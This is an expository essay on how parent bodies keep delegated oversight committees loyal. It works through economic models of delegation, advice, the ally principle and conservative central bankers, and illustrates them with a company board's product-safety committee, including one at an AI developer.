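# How to keep an oversight body loyal to the body that created it, with application to advanced AI

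## Why a body delegates oversight, and what loyalty means

An oversight body is a committee, trust, auditor or official that supervises some activity on behalf of a larger or busier body. Parliaments appoint committees to watch their intelligence services, company boards appoint committees to watch the accounts, and groups of states send inspectors into one another's nuclear plants. People usually create such a body because they cannot follow the activity themselves, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the body does what they would want. Economists and political scientists study this problem under the heading of delegation. It has become a practical problem for the companies that build advanced AI, some of which have handed safety decisions to small committees.

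A company whose product can do serious harm might have a board of twelve directors who meet six times a year. Before each release, its engineers write several hundred pages of safety reports, and no director reads them all. So the board passes a resolution giving four members, sitting as a safety committee, the right to stop a release. The four read the reports, question the engineers and decide, and the other eight learn the decision afterwards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI has a committee of this kind, which may halt a model even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit its release.

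The case has three parties. The board is the parent body, which creates the committee and gives it authority. The committee is the oversight body, or overseer. The company's management and engineers are the overseen party. (In the academic literature, the parent is the "principal" and the overseer its "agent".) The overseer is in an awkward position because it gets its power from the parent but nearly all its information from the people it supervises.

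### Why parents delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate oversight is lack of time. The economist Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, based his account of large organisations on the premise that decision-makers can consider only so many issues at once and absorb only so much data about each. The next reason is expertise. The textbook chapter *Delegation* points out that the typical legislator, even with a large staff, may be poorly equipped to respond to fast-changing technology. A committee that knows the field can fit the policy better to the facts, but it may want something different from what the legislature wants. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) adds that people lower down an organisation have direct access to facts that never reach the top, so the agent is often better suited to decide than the principal.

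Secrecy and speed matter more in some fields than in others. A parliament of six hundred members cannot expect to keep the details of a running intelligence operation secret, but a committee of nine perhaps can. The same secrecy prevents the other members from checking the committee's work. A board that meets every two months cannot stop a release scheduled before its next meeting. Aghion and Tirole (1997) observe in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

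A parent may also delegate to protect itself from its own weaknesses. Tai's *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* reverses the usual argument from information. In its model, an agency can keep political leaders from receiving or acting on information they would otherwise use. This can help when an outside party supplies the key facts and would give better ones to the agency than to the leaders. It may also reduce the risk of industry capturing elected officials, meaning getting them to serve its interests. A board that knows sales figures will weaken its resolve has a similar reason to delegate the decision.

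### What loyalty means

An overseer is loyal to the extent that it makes the decisions its parent would make with the same information. People easily mistake three other things for loyalty.

Loyalty is different from obedience. Suppose the board's resolution lists ten hazards for the committee to check, and the product passes on all ten, but the committee discovers an eleventh. Approving the release would obey the resolution, but a loyal committee would stop it, because the directors would stop it if they knew. Armies have long had to deal with this gap between an order and its purpose. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) traces the German doctrine of *Auftragstaktik* from the storm-trooper battalions of the First World War to the panzer units of the 1930s, which acted on their own initiative under only the most general orders. Because such orders specify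 so little, a commander who gives them has to rely on loyalty.

A loyal overseer may depart from its parent's present opinion because of what it knows, but not because it would prefer to take less or more risk. Suppose most of a company's directors believe a product is safe and want it on sale this week, but the committee they appointed to approve releases has read a test report that would change their minds. The committee would fail the board by clearing the release, even though most directors currently want it. If the directors have also read the report, understand it, and accept the risk, a loyal committee clears the release even if its own members would rather not.

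Charters and codes most often require overseers to be independent of the party they oversee, but here too an overseer can meet the requirement without being loyal. For example, a committee might consist of four outside experts who have never worked for the company, own none of its shares, and believe that nobody should sell such products at all. If they block every release, they are not deciding as the board would. A former employee who shares the board's view of acceptable risk might serve it better, though the board would have good reason to watch for old friendships.

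Loyalty also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Downs calls officials who are loyal to society as a whole "statesmen." A statesman on a reckless board's committee would often be disloyal to the board, and the public might benefit.

This definition raises two difficulties. First, the directors on a board of twelve may disagree, so "what the parent would decide" has to mean the result of the board's ordinary vote if every director had read the file. Second, the parent normally cannot run that test, because it delegated the work to avoid reading the file. When the committee stops a release, the other eight directors cannot tell from the decision alone whether its members found a real hazard or were protecting themselves from blame.

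Suppose the committee must set how many weeks of further testing a product needs. If the board knew what the committee knows, it would want ten weeks. The committee's members are more cautious and always want three weeks more than the board would, so their bias is three weeks, and left alone they would choose thirteen. The resolution lets them impose up to twelve weeks without the board's consent, and that range is their discretion. They choose twelve. The agency loss is the two-week difference between their choice and the ten weeks that a perfectly loyal and equally informed committee would have chosen.

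The board may have been right to delegate even if the agency loss is positive. If the directors had decided by themselves, without the facts, they might have guessed six weeks and been off by four weeks.

### Authority on paper and authority in fact

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will not do so if he knows much more than she does and their aims are close enough, because she would risk choosing something worse.

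In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several possible projects is good. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns them, he proposes *his* favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens. If an overloaded board has *E* = 0.1 and a diligent committee has *e* = 0.8, the board really decides only 10 of 100 cases, even though it keeps the formal right to decide them all. The committee really decides 72 (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), and in the other 18 neither has learned enough to act.

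If the board also hands over the formal right, the immediate effect is small. The change matters only when both sides know the facts and want different things, and both know the facts in only 8 of the 100 cases. The larger effect is on effort. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find things out, while the principal has less. The parent therefore gains initiative from its overseer but loses control over how the overseer uses it.

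Closer supervision can therefore backfire, but only when the agent has to discover what the right decision is. Aghion and Tirole's result concerns this kind of work. They set it apart from cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes the agent behave better. So a board can audit its committee for bribes without much reducing the committee's initiative, but reopening every technical judgement gives the committee less reason to investigate.

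Real authority can also end up with the people being overseen. Aghion and Tirole mention the common view that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A safety committee with an unquestioned right to stop a release is in much the same position as those executives if its only source of facts is the engineers who want to release.

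### Three ways in which loyalty fails

An overseer may follow its own aims. Downs sorts self-interested officials into climbers, who want power, income and prestige, and conservers, who want security and convenience. A conserver on the safety committee would be tempted to delay releases if the board blamed members for accidents but never for lost sales. Downs also describes zealots, who are sincere but loyal to a narrow policy. A member who has spent a career on one hazard may delay releases because of it, even when the board would approve them if fully informed.

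An overseer, such as a committee, may instead come to serve the party it oversees, which is called capture. Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the advice to appoint the agent whose aims are closest to one's own. Following it helps mainly against an overseer with aims of its own, since a like-minded member can still come to depend on the people he supervises.

The overseer may instead serve one faction of the parent body. This is clearest in legislatures, because their members also belong to parties. Müller (2000) argues in *Political parties in parliamentary democracies* that in Western Europe parties are the main means by which the constitutional chain of delegation works in practice, and that party representatives in public office are ultimately agents of the party organisation outside parliament. A committee member may thus be an agent of both the legislature and a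 party. On a company board, the faction might be a group of investors who nominated three of the four members. Downs describes loyalty to a single person. Heads of bureaus prize it in their immediate subordinates because the heads must sometimes do things that would embarrass them if made public. Such loyalty can work against the parent body, since its other members are among the people the head wants to keep from finding out. Service to a faction is also hard to detect while the faction holds the majority, because the committee then does what the parent would have voted to do anyway.

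### How losses add up along a chain

An overseer's parent body usually answers to someone else. Directors act for shareholders or for a charitable purpose, and legislators act for voters. Creating an overseer lengthens this chain of accountability, and Downs proposed as one of his "laws" that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

Suppose that shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a safety committee, and the committee instructs the company's engineers. The chain holds when the board decides as informed shareholders would, the committee decides as the informed board would, and the engineers do what the committee decided. Suppose also that each of these three links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 decisions, the board makes 900 as informed shareholders would, the committee carries through 810 of those, and the engineers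 carry out 729. The whole chain therefore holds about 73% of the time.

Assuming that the three links fail independently gives a result close to the worst case, in which they never fail on the same decision and the chain holds 70% of the time. In the best case, they always fail together, for example because one concealed test result misleads everybody, and the chain holds 90% of the time. But no link can then notice another's mistake.

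The direction of the effect has wide support, although nobody has measured the 90% figure and real failures are seldom all-or-nothing. Downs held that officials distort both the reports they pass up and the orders they pass down, and that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate with each level. The economist Gordon Tullock, quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, called the process "whispering down the lane" and thought that error would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. (In the arithmetic above, the share of decisions that survives shrinks exponentially.) Long chains are fairly common. President Kennedy's most senior appointments in 1960 came in four layers, and by 1992 the number of layers had tripled, according to Brookings' *Thickening Government*. At 90% a layer, four layers would pass on about 66% of decisions intact and twelve about 28%.

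A parent body cannot control some links in the chain of delegation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates judgement to a commercial AI system whose limits the vendor has already set in training. The organisation can change its prompts and procedures, but it cannot change those limits.

When the parent can act, it may shorten the chain or bypass part of it. Downs thought that people at the top need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look wasteful, to learn how much the official channel distorts information. In the three-link example, suppose one link gets a second, independent channel that is also right 90% of the time. That link would then fail one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, and the whole chain would be right about 80% of the time instead of 73%. This holds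 only if the parent can tell which channel to believe when the two disagree.

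## How much discretion to give a body that partly disagrees

In the testing example, the committee always wanted three more weeks of testing than its board would have chosen, and the board let it require up to twelve weeks. A standard model of delegation, which the economist Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977, gives that limit if the right amount of testing could be anything from 0 to 15 weeks.

### A model with a single decision

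We measure the decision as a fraction of fifteen weeks, so the right decision is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and we assume that every value is equally likely. The committee learns *t* by reading the reports, while the board knows only the range. The board wants the decision to equal *t*, and the committee wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the committee's bias. A bias of three weeks makes *b* = 0.2. The board's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and *t*, so an error of two weeks causes four times the loss of an error of one. Neither side can pay the other to decide differently. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) uses this version as its benchmark.

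If the board decides by itself, its best guess is the midpoint, 0.5. Its error is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so its average squared error is a third of the largest squared error, or 0.25 / 3 = 1/12 (about 0.083).

If the board hands the decision over without limits, the committee always chooses *t* + *b*. The decision is then wrong by *b*, and the loss is *b*². Full delegation therefore beats guessing when *b*² is less than 1/12, or when *b* is below about 0.289. On the fifteen-week scale, that is a bias of less than about 4.3 weeks.

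The board can also delegate with a ceiling and forbid any decision above 1 − *b*. With a bias of three weeks the ceiling is 0.8, or twelve weeks. Two cases then arise:

- When *t* is below 1 − 2*b*, the committee's favourite decision lies under the ceiling. The committee takes it, and the board loses *b*² as before. This happens with probability 1 − 2*b*.
- When *t* is higher, the committee wants more than the ceiling allows and settles for the ceiling. The decision is too high by *b* at the bottom of this stretch, exactly right in the middle, and too low by *b* at the top. The average squared error is *b*²/3, and the probability is 2*b*.

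Adding the two gives (1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3, which simplifies to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

A ceiling can make delegation worthwhile when full delegation is not. If the committee's bias is *b* = 0.3, the board loses 0.09 by delegating fully and 0.083 by guessing. If these were its only options, it would keep the decision and ignore the committee's knowledge. With a ceiling at 0.7, the loss from delegating falls to 0.09 − 0.036 = 0.054, well below the loss from guessing. If the ceiling is lowered as the bias grows, delegation remains better than guessing for every bias below 0.5. At 0.5, the ceiling is at the middle of the range and the committee always wants at least that much, so the board gets the same decision it would have made without a committee.

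### Where the limit should go

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule for setting the ceiling when the overseer already knows the facts. The ceiling should equal the decision the parent would choose if it knew only that the ceiling had constrained the overseer. With *b* = 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.7, the committee is constrained whenever *t* is above 0.4, and the values of *t* from 0.4 to 1 average 0.7, as the rule requires. A ceiling of 0.8 would constrain the committee whenever *t* was above 0.5. Those values average 0.75, so the board would gain by lowering the ceiling.

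The board does not need to know the bias precisely. If it believes that *b* is 0.2 and sets the ceiling at 0.8, when *b* is really 0.3, its loss is about 0.057. The best ceiling would give 0.054, and unlimited delegation would give 0.09, which is far worse. A mistake about the direction of the bias is more serious. If the committee wants too little testing, a ceiling does not restrain it, and the board needs to set a floor (a minimum number of weeks) instead.

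Without payments, the board cannot improve on the ceiling with a more elaborate rule. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) cites two proofs from 2009 that in this setting the best limit on discretion does as well as the best mechanism of any kind. Later work has relaxed the assumptions of equal likelihood, squared losses and constant bias. Ball and Gao trace a series of results in which a single unbroken range of permitted decisions remains best under increasingly general conditions.

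That conclusion depends on the facts varying smoothly. Anesi and Seidmann study cases with only a few possible states of the world, where the parent often does better by forbidding compromises. They give the example of juries, which many people believe are too eager to reach a verdict and may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

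The same thing can happen with product testing. Suppose a product is either harmless and needs no further tests, or hazardous and needs the full fifteen weeks. A committee with a bias of 0.3 would order four and a half weeks for a harmless product if the board let it choose any length. If the board permits only zero or fifteen weeks, the committee chooses zero, because four and a half is nearer to zero than to fifteen. It still chooses fifteen for a hazardous product, so the board gets exactly the decisions it wants, as it would with any bias up to 0.5.

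A parent may have another reason to remove the middle option when the overseer has to work to learn the facts. In Ball and Gao's model, an overseer who has learned nothing would like to pick a safe decision near the average. If the parent forbids decisions in that region, an uninformed overseer must settle for a decision it likes less, so it investigates harder. If the overseer's bias is small enough, the best set of permitted decisions has both a ceiling and such a gap.

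### Asking for advice instead

A cautious board might prefer to keep the decision and ask the committee for a recommendation. This is less safe than it looks. If the board knows the committee always wants three extra weeks, it can subtract three weeks from whatever the committee recommends, but the committee will expect this and add three more.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of game for what economists call cheap talk, where the adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. They showed that the listener can believe the adviser only when its statements are imprecise. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has just two messages, "low" and "high", with the dividing line at *t* = 0.3. The board chooses 0.15 if it hears "low" and 0.65 if it hears "high", the middle of each range. When *t* is exactly 0.3, the committee wants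 0.4, which is equally far from both decisions. It prefers 0.15 when *t* is lower and 0.65 when *t* is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which side of the line *t* is on. If the board tried to get a more exact figure, the committee would exaggerate.

This advice leaves the board with a loss of about 0.031, compared with 0.01 if it fully delegated to the same committee. The dividing line lies at 0.5 − 2*b*, so it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. Beyond that point, the board should believe nothing the committee says. With two messages, the loss is *b*² + 1/48, compared with *b*² under full delegation. A smaller bias permits more messages, but the loss stays above *b*². So in this model, full delegation is better than advice whenever the advice is informative.

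| Bias *b* | Parent decides alone | Parent takes advice | Full delegation | Ceiling at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Delegation has this advantage because the board commits in advance to accepting the committee's decisions. Suppose the committee, with its bias of three weeks, orders nine weeks of testing. The board can work out that six would have been right, and it will be tempted to cut the figure. If it does, the committee will order twelve the next time, and will once again be only an adviser. To get the benefit of delegation, the board has to accept decisions it knows are somewhat wrong.

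Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds that a principal does better to delegate a decision to an informed agent than to ask for its advice and decide alone, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for the many boards that delegate a decision but reserve the right to reverse it. An overseer that expects a veto has reason to propose whatever will pass, so the parent body loses some of the knowledge it delegated to obtain.

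Taking advice can still be better than delegating under other assumptions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's result need not hold if the agent's disagreement with the principal depends on facts that only the agent sees. Communication may then carry more information, and either option can be better. They also mention cases where the agent knows only part of what matters or the principal has private information too. The committee's advice is also no longer cheap talk if the board can check it against documents.

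### Whom to appoint, and how much to let them decide

The earlier discussion of capture used the ally principle as a rule about appointments, under which a parent chooses the agent whose aims are closest to its own. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) uses the same name for an axiom of institutional design about how much freedom to give whichever agent the parent has: all else equal, principals will delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences.

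Both versions hold in the model with a ceiling. If two equally informed candidates have biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the board should appoint the first, because its loss will be 0.009 instead of 0.054. The ceiling should be 0.9 for the first candidate and 0.7 for the second. It hardly matters for the first, where it reduces the board's loss by little more than 0.001, but for the second it reduces the loss by 0.036. This suggests that a board should put more effort into setting limits when it must accept members whom others nominate than when it can choose its overseers freely.

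The proof of the appointment version requires candidates who differ only in their aims. According to *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010), the standard models also assume fully informed agents and treat an agency as if it were one person with one set of preferences. Where those assumptions fail, an appointee whose aims are further from the parent's may serve it better. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) concludes that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion, but many depend on assuming that uncertainty is equally large whichever policy the decision-maker picks. That is a strong assumption, since people can usually predict the effects of a familiar policy better than those of a new one.

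The version about discretion holds less reliably. In the clearest case, a government's officials have little capacity to carry out policy. Huber and McCarty (2004) argue in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* that low capacity weakens officials' incentives to comply with legislation, and that the usual principles of delegation then break down. As Jo explains their result, the legislature gives *more* discretion to an agent whose views are further from its own, though it would still choose a close agent over a distant one. A plausible reading is that a loose limit which a reluctant official will respect is more useful to the legislature than a tight one he will ignore. Wide discretion may therefore not mean that the legislature trusts the official.

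An overseer's discretion can fail to shrink as its bias grows, even when it is perfectly competent. With the product that is either harmless or hazardous, once the committee's bias exceeds 0.5, Anesi and Seidmann's formula gives the board's best menu as two decisions, *b* − 0.5 and *b* + 0.5. At a bias of 0.6 the committee may order one and a half weeks or sixteen and a half, and at 0.7 it may order three weeks or eighteen. The more biased committee has the same number of options, but both are higher. The board has to raise them together, because otherwise the committee would order the long test for harmless products too. The appointment version still holds, because the board's loss rises with the committee's bias, from 0.01 to 0.04.

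Anesi and Seidmann prove that version without relying on these particular numbers. The parent could offer the less biased candidate whatever menu suits the more biased one, and lose no more than it would with the more biased one. It can then improve the menu. No similar argument shows that the better menu must be larger.

### Uncertainty about the facts and about the overseer

The more uncertain the parent is about the facts, the more it gains from an informed overseer. Suppose the range of possible right decisions doubles in width, growing equally at each end, while the bias stays at 0.3. The board's loss from guessing rises from 0.083 to 0.333, but its loss under the best limits, by Anesi and Seidmann's formula, rises only from 0.054 to 0.072. Delegation therefore reduces the board's loss by 0.261, compared with 0.029 before. The range within which the committee may choose freely grows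 from 0.4 to 1.4, or from 40% to 70% of the possible right decisions.

Either extreme facts or a biased overseer can lead to an extreme decision. When the facts can vary widely and the bias is small and known, an unusual decision most likely reflects unusual facts, so the parent should allow it.

Uncertainty about the overseer's bias has the opposite effect, reducing how much discretion it should get. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) models a constitution writer who must set limits for a future politician without knowing which way that politician will lean. In one example, an external threat may call for defence spending anywhere from 2 units below normal to 2 units above, and the politician's bias may be anywhere from 1 unit below to 1 unit above. The best constitution lets the politician choose any level from 1.5 units below normal to 1.5 above. If the bias could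 be as large as 1.8 units in either direction, this range would narrow to 1.1 units on each side. If the threat could vary by 3 units and the bias by only 1, it would widen to 2.5 units on each side.

Laussel and Long's answer includes both a minimum and a maximum. A parent that knows its overseer is too cautious needs only one limit. But a board that has just appointed four outside experts may not know whether they will ask for too much testing or too little, so it should set both. As it learns from their decisions which way they lean, it can drop one limit or widen the range.

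Neither effect always holds. Holmström found that greater risk is guaranteed to widen the best range of discretion only if losses are quadratic. Anesi and Seidmann construct a case with three states of unequal probability in which more risk makes delegation less valuable. Laussel and Long assume throughout that the facts are more uncertain than the politician's bias.

### What the evidence can test

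Political scientists have looked for evidence of the ally principle mainly in American legislation. They ask whether legislatures delegate more to the executive when one party controls both branches (unified government) than when each is controlled by a different party (divided government). Jo reviews the main studies and finds that their results disagree.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran (1999) used summaries of important acts of Congress since the Second World War. They found that Congress delegated less under divided government, and that legislators were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party. John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) studied state statutes from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. They took a more detailed statute as a sign that the legislature had left the agency less discretion. Anesi and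 Seidmann count Huber and Shipan's data as support for the ally principle, but Jo finds the results unclear. The effect of party control in the regression is spread over two coefficients, and Jo objects that Huber and Shipan added these up without reporting how the two were correlated, so readers cannot judge whether the total is reliable. Craig Volden (2002) studied how state legislatures delegated powers over a welfare programme for families with children. His study covered 1935 to 1996 and found no association between delegation and divided government.

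The tests are indirect because nobody has a good measure of an agency's preferences. They use divided government as a proxy for a large bias, assuming that a legislature facing a friendly executive will get a friendly agency. But an agency may disagree with the legislature even when the same party controls both branches, because career civil servants often stay when the party in power changes. In Jo's model, an agency's policy can depend entirely on these civil servants if overruling them takes the agency's head too much effort.

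These studies also mostly concern how much legislatures delegate, and provide almost no evidence about whom they would appoint. Theory gives only weak support to the claim that a more biased agency should get less discretion. If a somewhat more biased agency should sometimes get a different menu of options rather than a smaller one, Volden's finding is only weak evidence against the models. Epstein and O'Halloran's result also does not show that closer allies would have served Congress better.

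In a laboratory, experimenters don't have to measure how far interests diverge, because they set it themselves. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had 466 participants in Amsterdam play managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of three projects suited the circumstances. In three of the four circumstances both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The probability of agreement was 75%, 60% or 40%, depending on the session. When managers had to delegate, they could strike projects off the worker's list. A manager interested only in money should have left three projects on the list at 75%, two at 60% and one at 40%. The managers left 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7 on average. They restricted workers more as interests diverged, but where the conflict was worst they left workers more choice than the theory recommends.

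When managers could choose between delegating and asking for advice, they usually kept the decision. They did so 63% of the time when interests were closest, 65% in the middle and 71% when interests were most distant, though the trend was not statistically significant. This does not refute Dessein's result, because the workers' disagreement depended on facts only they knew, and theory allows advice to do better in that case. Workers mostly told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and mostly lied when they did not. In earlier rounds, where the experimenters imposed one arrangement or the other, managers earned significantly more with advice than with delegation at the middle level of agreement and about the same at the other two. However, players met a new, anonymous partner in every round, so managers could not learn a particular worker's habits, as a board can with a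 committee it keeps for years.

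## When the closest ally is the wrong appointment

In the basic model, the committee reads the file and decides alone, so a member who shares the board's aims gives the board what it wants. Most real overseers work through staff, answer to reviewers or bargain with outsiders, and other people try to predict their decisions. All these people adjust to whoever holds the post, so appointing someone with exactly the board's aims can produce a result the board does not want.

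### A head who works through staff

Suppose the safety committee has a chair and a permanent staff of analysts. The analysts draft each testing order, and the chair either signs the draft or rewrites it, which takes time and loses her some goodwill. Jo models an agency this way, with a head and a subordinate who both know the facts. The subordinate moves first, knowing that the head will change a draft only if it is bad enough to be worth changing.

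We can measure each position in weeks above the number that a fully informed board would order, which puts the board at 0. The staff want three weeks more, so they are at +3. The chair will override a draft only if it is more than two weeks away from what she wants. If she shares the board's aims, she is also at 0 and would override a draft of +3. The staff therefore submit +2, the most she will tolerate, and she signs it, so the board gets two weeks too many even though it appointed a chair who shares its aims.

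A chair at −2, who wants less testing than the board does, will accept nothing above 0. The staff therefore submit 0, which is exactly what the board wants, although both the chair and the staff would prefer a different level. A chair at −3 would bring the result down to −1, which is less testing than the board wants, and a chair at +1 would let the staff have the +3 they want.

Jo calls this the "overshooting effect". The right amount of overshoot depends on how hard it is to override the staff, not on how extreme they are. If they wanted ten extra weeks, the best chair would still be at −2. But when the staff are only half a week from the board, an ally at 0 leaves the outcome only half a week from what the board wants, so the board would gain little by looking for anyone else.

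The board must know which way the staff lean and roughly how much the chair will tolerate. If it appoints a chair at −2 and she turns out to override anything more than half a week from her own view, the result is −1.5, while an ally with the same tolerance would have given +0.5. In this example, the chair at −2 is a better choice than an ally only if her tolerance is more than one week. For the same reason, a board that has appointed a lenient chair to offset strict staff should not then hire assistants to help her rewrite drafts. Jo suggests that this is one reason agencies remain hard for their heads to control, since whoever chose the head to suit the existing arrangement does not want to change it.

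The model also helps explain why studies of divided government disagree. With staff at +3 and a head at −2, policy ends up at 0. That is ideal for a legislature at 0 but two units away from what a legislature at −2 wants, even though the legislature at −2 agrees with the head completely. It may therefore have less reason to delegate than the legislature that disagrees with the head.

The ally principle holds again when overriding is easy, because a chair who can rewrite everything without effort gets her own way. Poor supervision can also restore it. In one of Jo's extensions, the chair sees only some of the drafts. If she sees half of them and her position is −2, staff at +3 do better to submit +3 and hope she misses it. The board then gets +3 half the time and −2 the other half, which is worse than the steady +2 it would get from an ally. The best chair is now at −1, and the staff submit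 +1 to her. If the chair sees only one draft in five, the staff submit +3 even to an ally, and the ally becomes the best choice.

In another extension, larger changes to a draft are harder for the chair to make. Suppose she always settles halfway between the staff's draft and her own view. Staff who want +3 submit +6 to a chair at 0 and +8 to a chair at −2, and they get +3 either way. The chair's aims don't affect the outcome, so the board should try to find staff who share its aims rather than a chair who does.

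A head whose aims are far from the staff's may also learn less from them. Jo finds that when the staff know facts that the head doesn't, a head and staff with similar aims can produce policy with less uncertainty. In *Leadership with Trustworthy Associates*, Dewan and Squintani (2017) reach a related conclusion about political groups, that a leader can trust advice only from associates who are ideologically close. The chair at −2 gets the right answer in the basic example because she already knows the facts. If she had to rely on analysts who want five more weeks than she does, she might learn very little.

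### An agent who must satisfy a reviewer

A parent cares about both what its overseer wants and how carefully it works. Turner (2019), in *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, models an agent who makes policy and can invest in making it well, a reviewer who can reject the policy, and a principal who is affected by the result. If a board's committee writes a testing standard that a regulator may strike down, the board is the principal, the regulator is the reviewer, and the committee is the agent, even though it oversees the engineers. Turner finds that when review gives the agent more reason to invest, the principal benefits from an agent whose bias is opposite to the reviewer's.

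A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The board wants a standard at 0, and the regulator wants a laxer one at −2. If the regulator rejects the committee's standard, a rule at −2 with no quality applies. All three value each point of quality at 1, and each loses the square of the distance between the standard that applies and the one it wants. The regulator will therefore accept a standard at 0 only if it has at least 4 points of quality. Each point takes the committee 1.5 in effort, more than the committee values it, so without review it would produce none.

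| Committee wants | Review | Standard | Quality | Net value to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ally) | effective | −0.67 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| +1 | effective | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 (ally) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | none | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The ally gives way to the regulator because it does not mind a slightly laxer standard enough to do the extra work. The committee at +1 minds laxness more and starts further from the regulator, so when it compromises it ends up at the board's ideal, with more than twice the quality the ally produces. A committee at −1, which leans the same way as the regulator, would be the worst of the three under effective review, because it would produce a lax standard with very little work behind it, worth −1.33 to the board.

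The last two rows show why the board gains only if the review is effective. A regulator that approves everything gives neither committee a reason to work, and the board is better off with its ally. The same is true if the regulator cannot recognise good work or rejects every standard regardless of its quality. The benefit of bias is also limited. If no committee can produce more than 4 points of quality, the board gains nothing extra from a committee that leans further than +1.

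### An overseer stricter than its parent

A parent may want to bind itself. The best-known example comes from monetary policy. Firms and workers sign wage contracts based on the inflation they expect. Unexpected inflation after they sign would raise employment for a while, so the government is tempted to create it. Firms and workers know this and expect higher inflation from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

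Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People expect less inflation from such a banker and sign contracts accordingly. But the banker also does less to protect employment after an economic shock. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

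In a simple version of the model, each point of unexpected inflation raises employment by one point. The government wants no inflation and employment two points above normal, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets. Unforeseeable shocks push employment up or down by three points, and the banker can respond to them after firms and workers have signed their contracts.

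| Banker's weight on inflation, relative to the government's | Average inflation | Employment change after a shock | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (ally) | 2 | ±1.5 | 12.5 |
| Twice | 1 | ±2 | 10 |
| Four times | 0.5 | ±2.4 | 10.4 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | ±3 | 13 |

The best banker in this example cares a little over twice as much about inflation as the government does, but one who cares only about inflation is a worse choice than an ally.

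The same problem can arise with product safety. Suppose a board has told its engineers that it will hold back any product with unfinished tests. When the release date arrives, holding the product back would lose sales, so the board would rather make an exception. The engineers expect this and leave tests unfinished. If a stricter committee has the final say, they finish the tests. Judged one decision at a time, the committee is disloyal, because it sometimes blocks a product that the fully informed board would release. The board still gains from appointing it, but only because of what the engineers do beforehand. If they can't influence a hazard in advance, the committee's strictness is a bias that doesn't benefit the board.

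The parent must also be unable to overrule the overseer immediately. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, describes a legislature that complains its banker keeps interest rates too high but reappoints him to keep expected inflation low in the next period. He takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil", which the government will overrule as soon as they really disagree. He answers that legislatures are slow, so a bank whose charter the legislature can revoke may still be useful if revoking it takes time and the benefit of surprise inflation is brief. Rogoff admits that this account is incomplete, because a unanimous legislature would presumably have nobody who wanted to cause delay. A board of twelve that can meet by telephone can act much faster than a legislature, so delay gives its overseer much less protection.

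Another objection, which Rogoff attributes to Matthew Canzoneri, is that the public can never be sure what a central banker really wants. Rogoff replies that the appointment may still help if people can judge roughly which kinds of candidate are stricter, for instance from their careers and past statements. Engineers could judge a committee member the same way.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that the right inflation target can make the ally the better appointment again, ahead of Rogoff's banker. The target should equal the socially best inflation rate minus the amount by which the bank would otherwise exceed it. In the example, the government would tell a like-minded banker to aim for inflation of −2. He would overshoot by two points on average, bringing average inflation to zero, and would still respond to shocks as the government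 wishes. The loss falls to 8.5, compared with 10 for the banker who cares twice as much about inflation. The correction is complete only if changes in employment do not persist from one period to the next.

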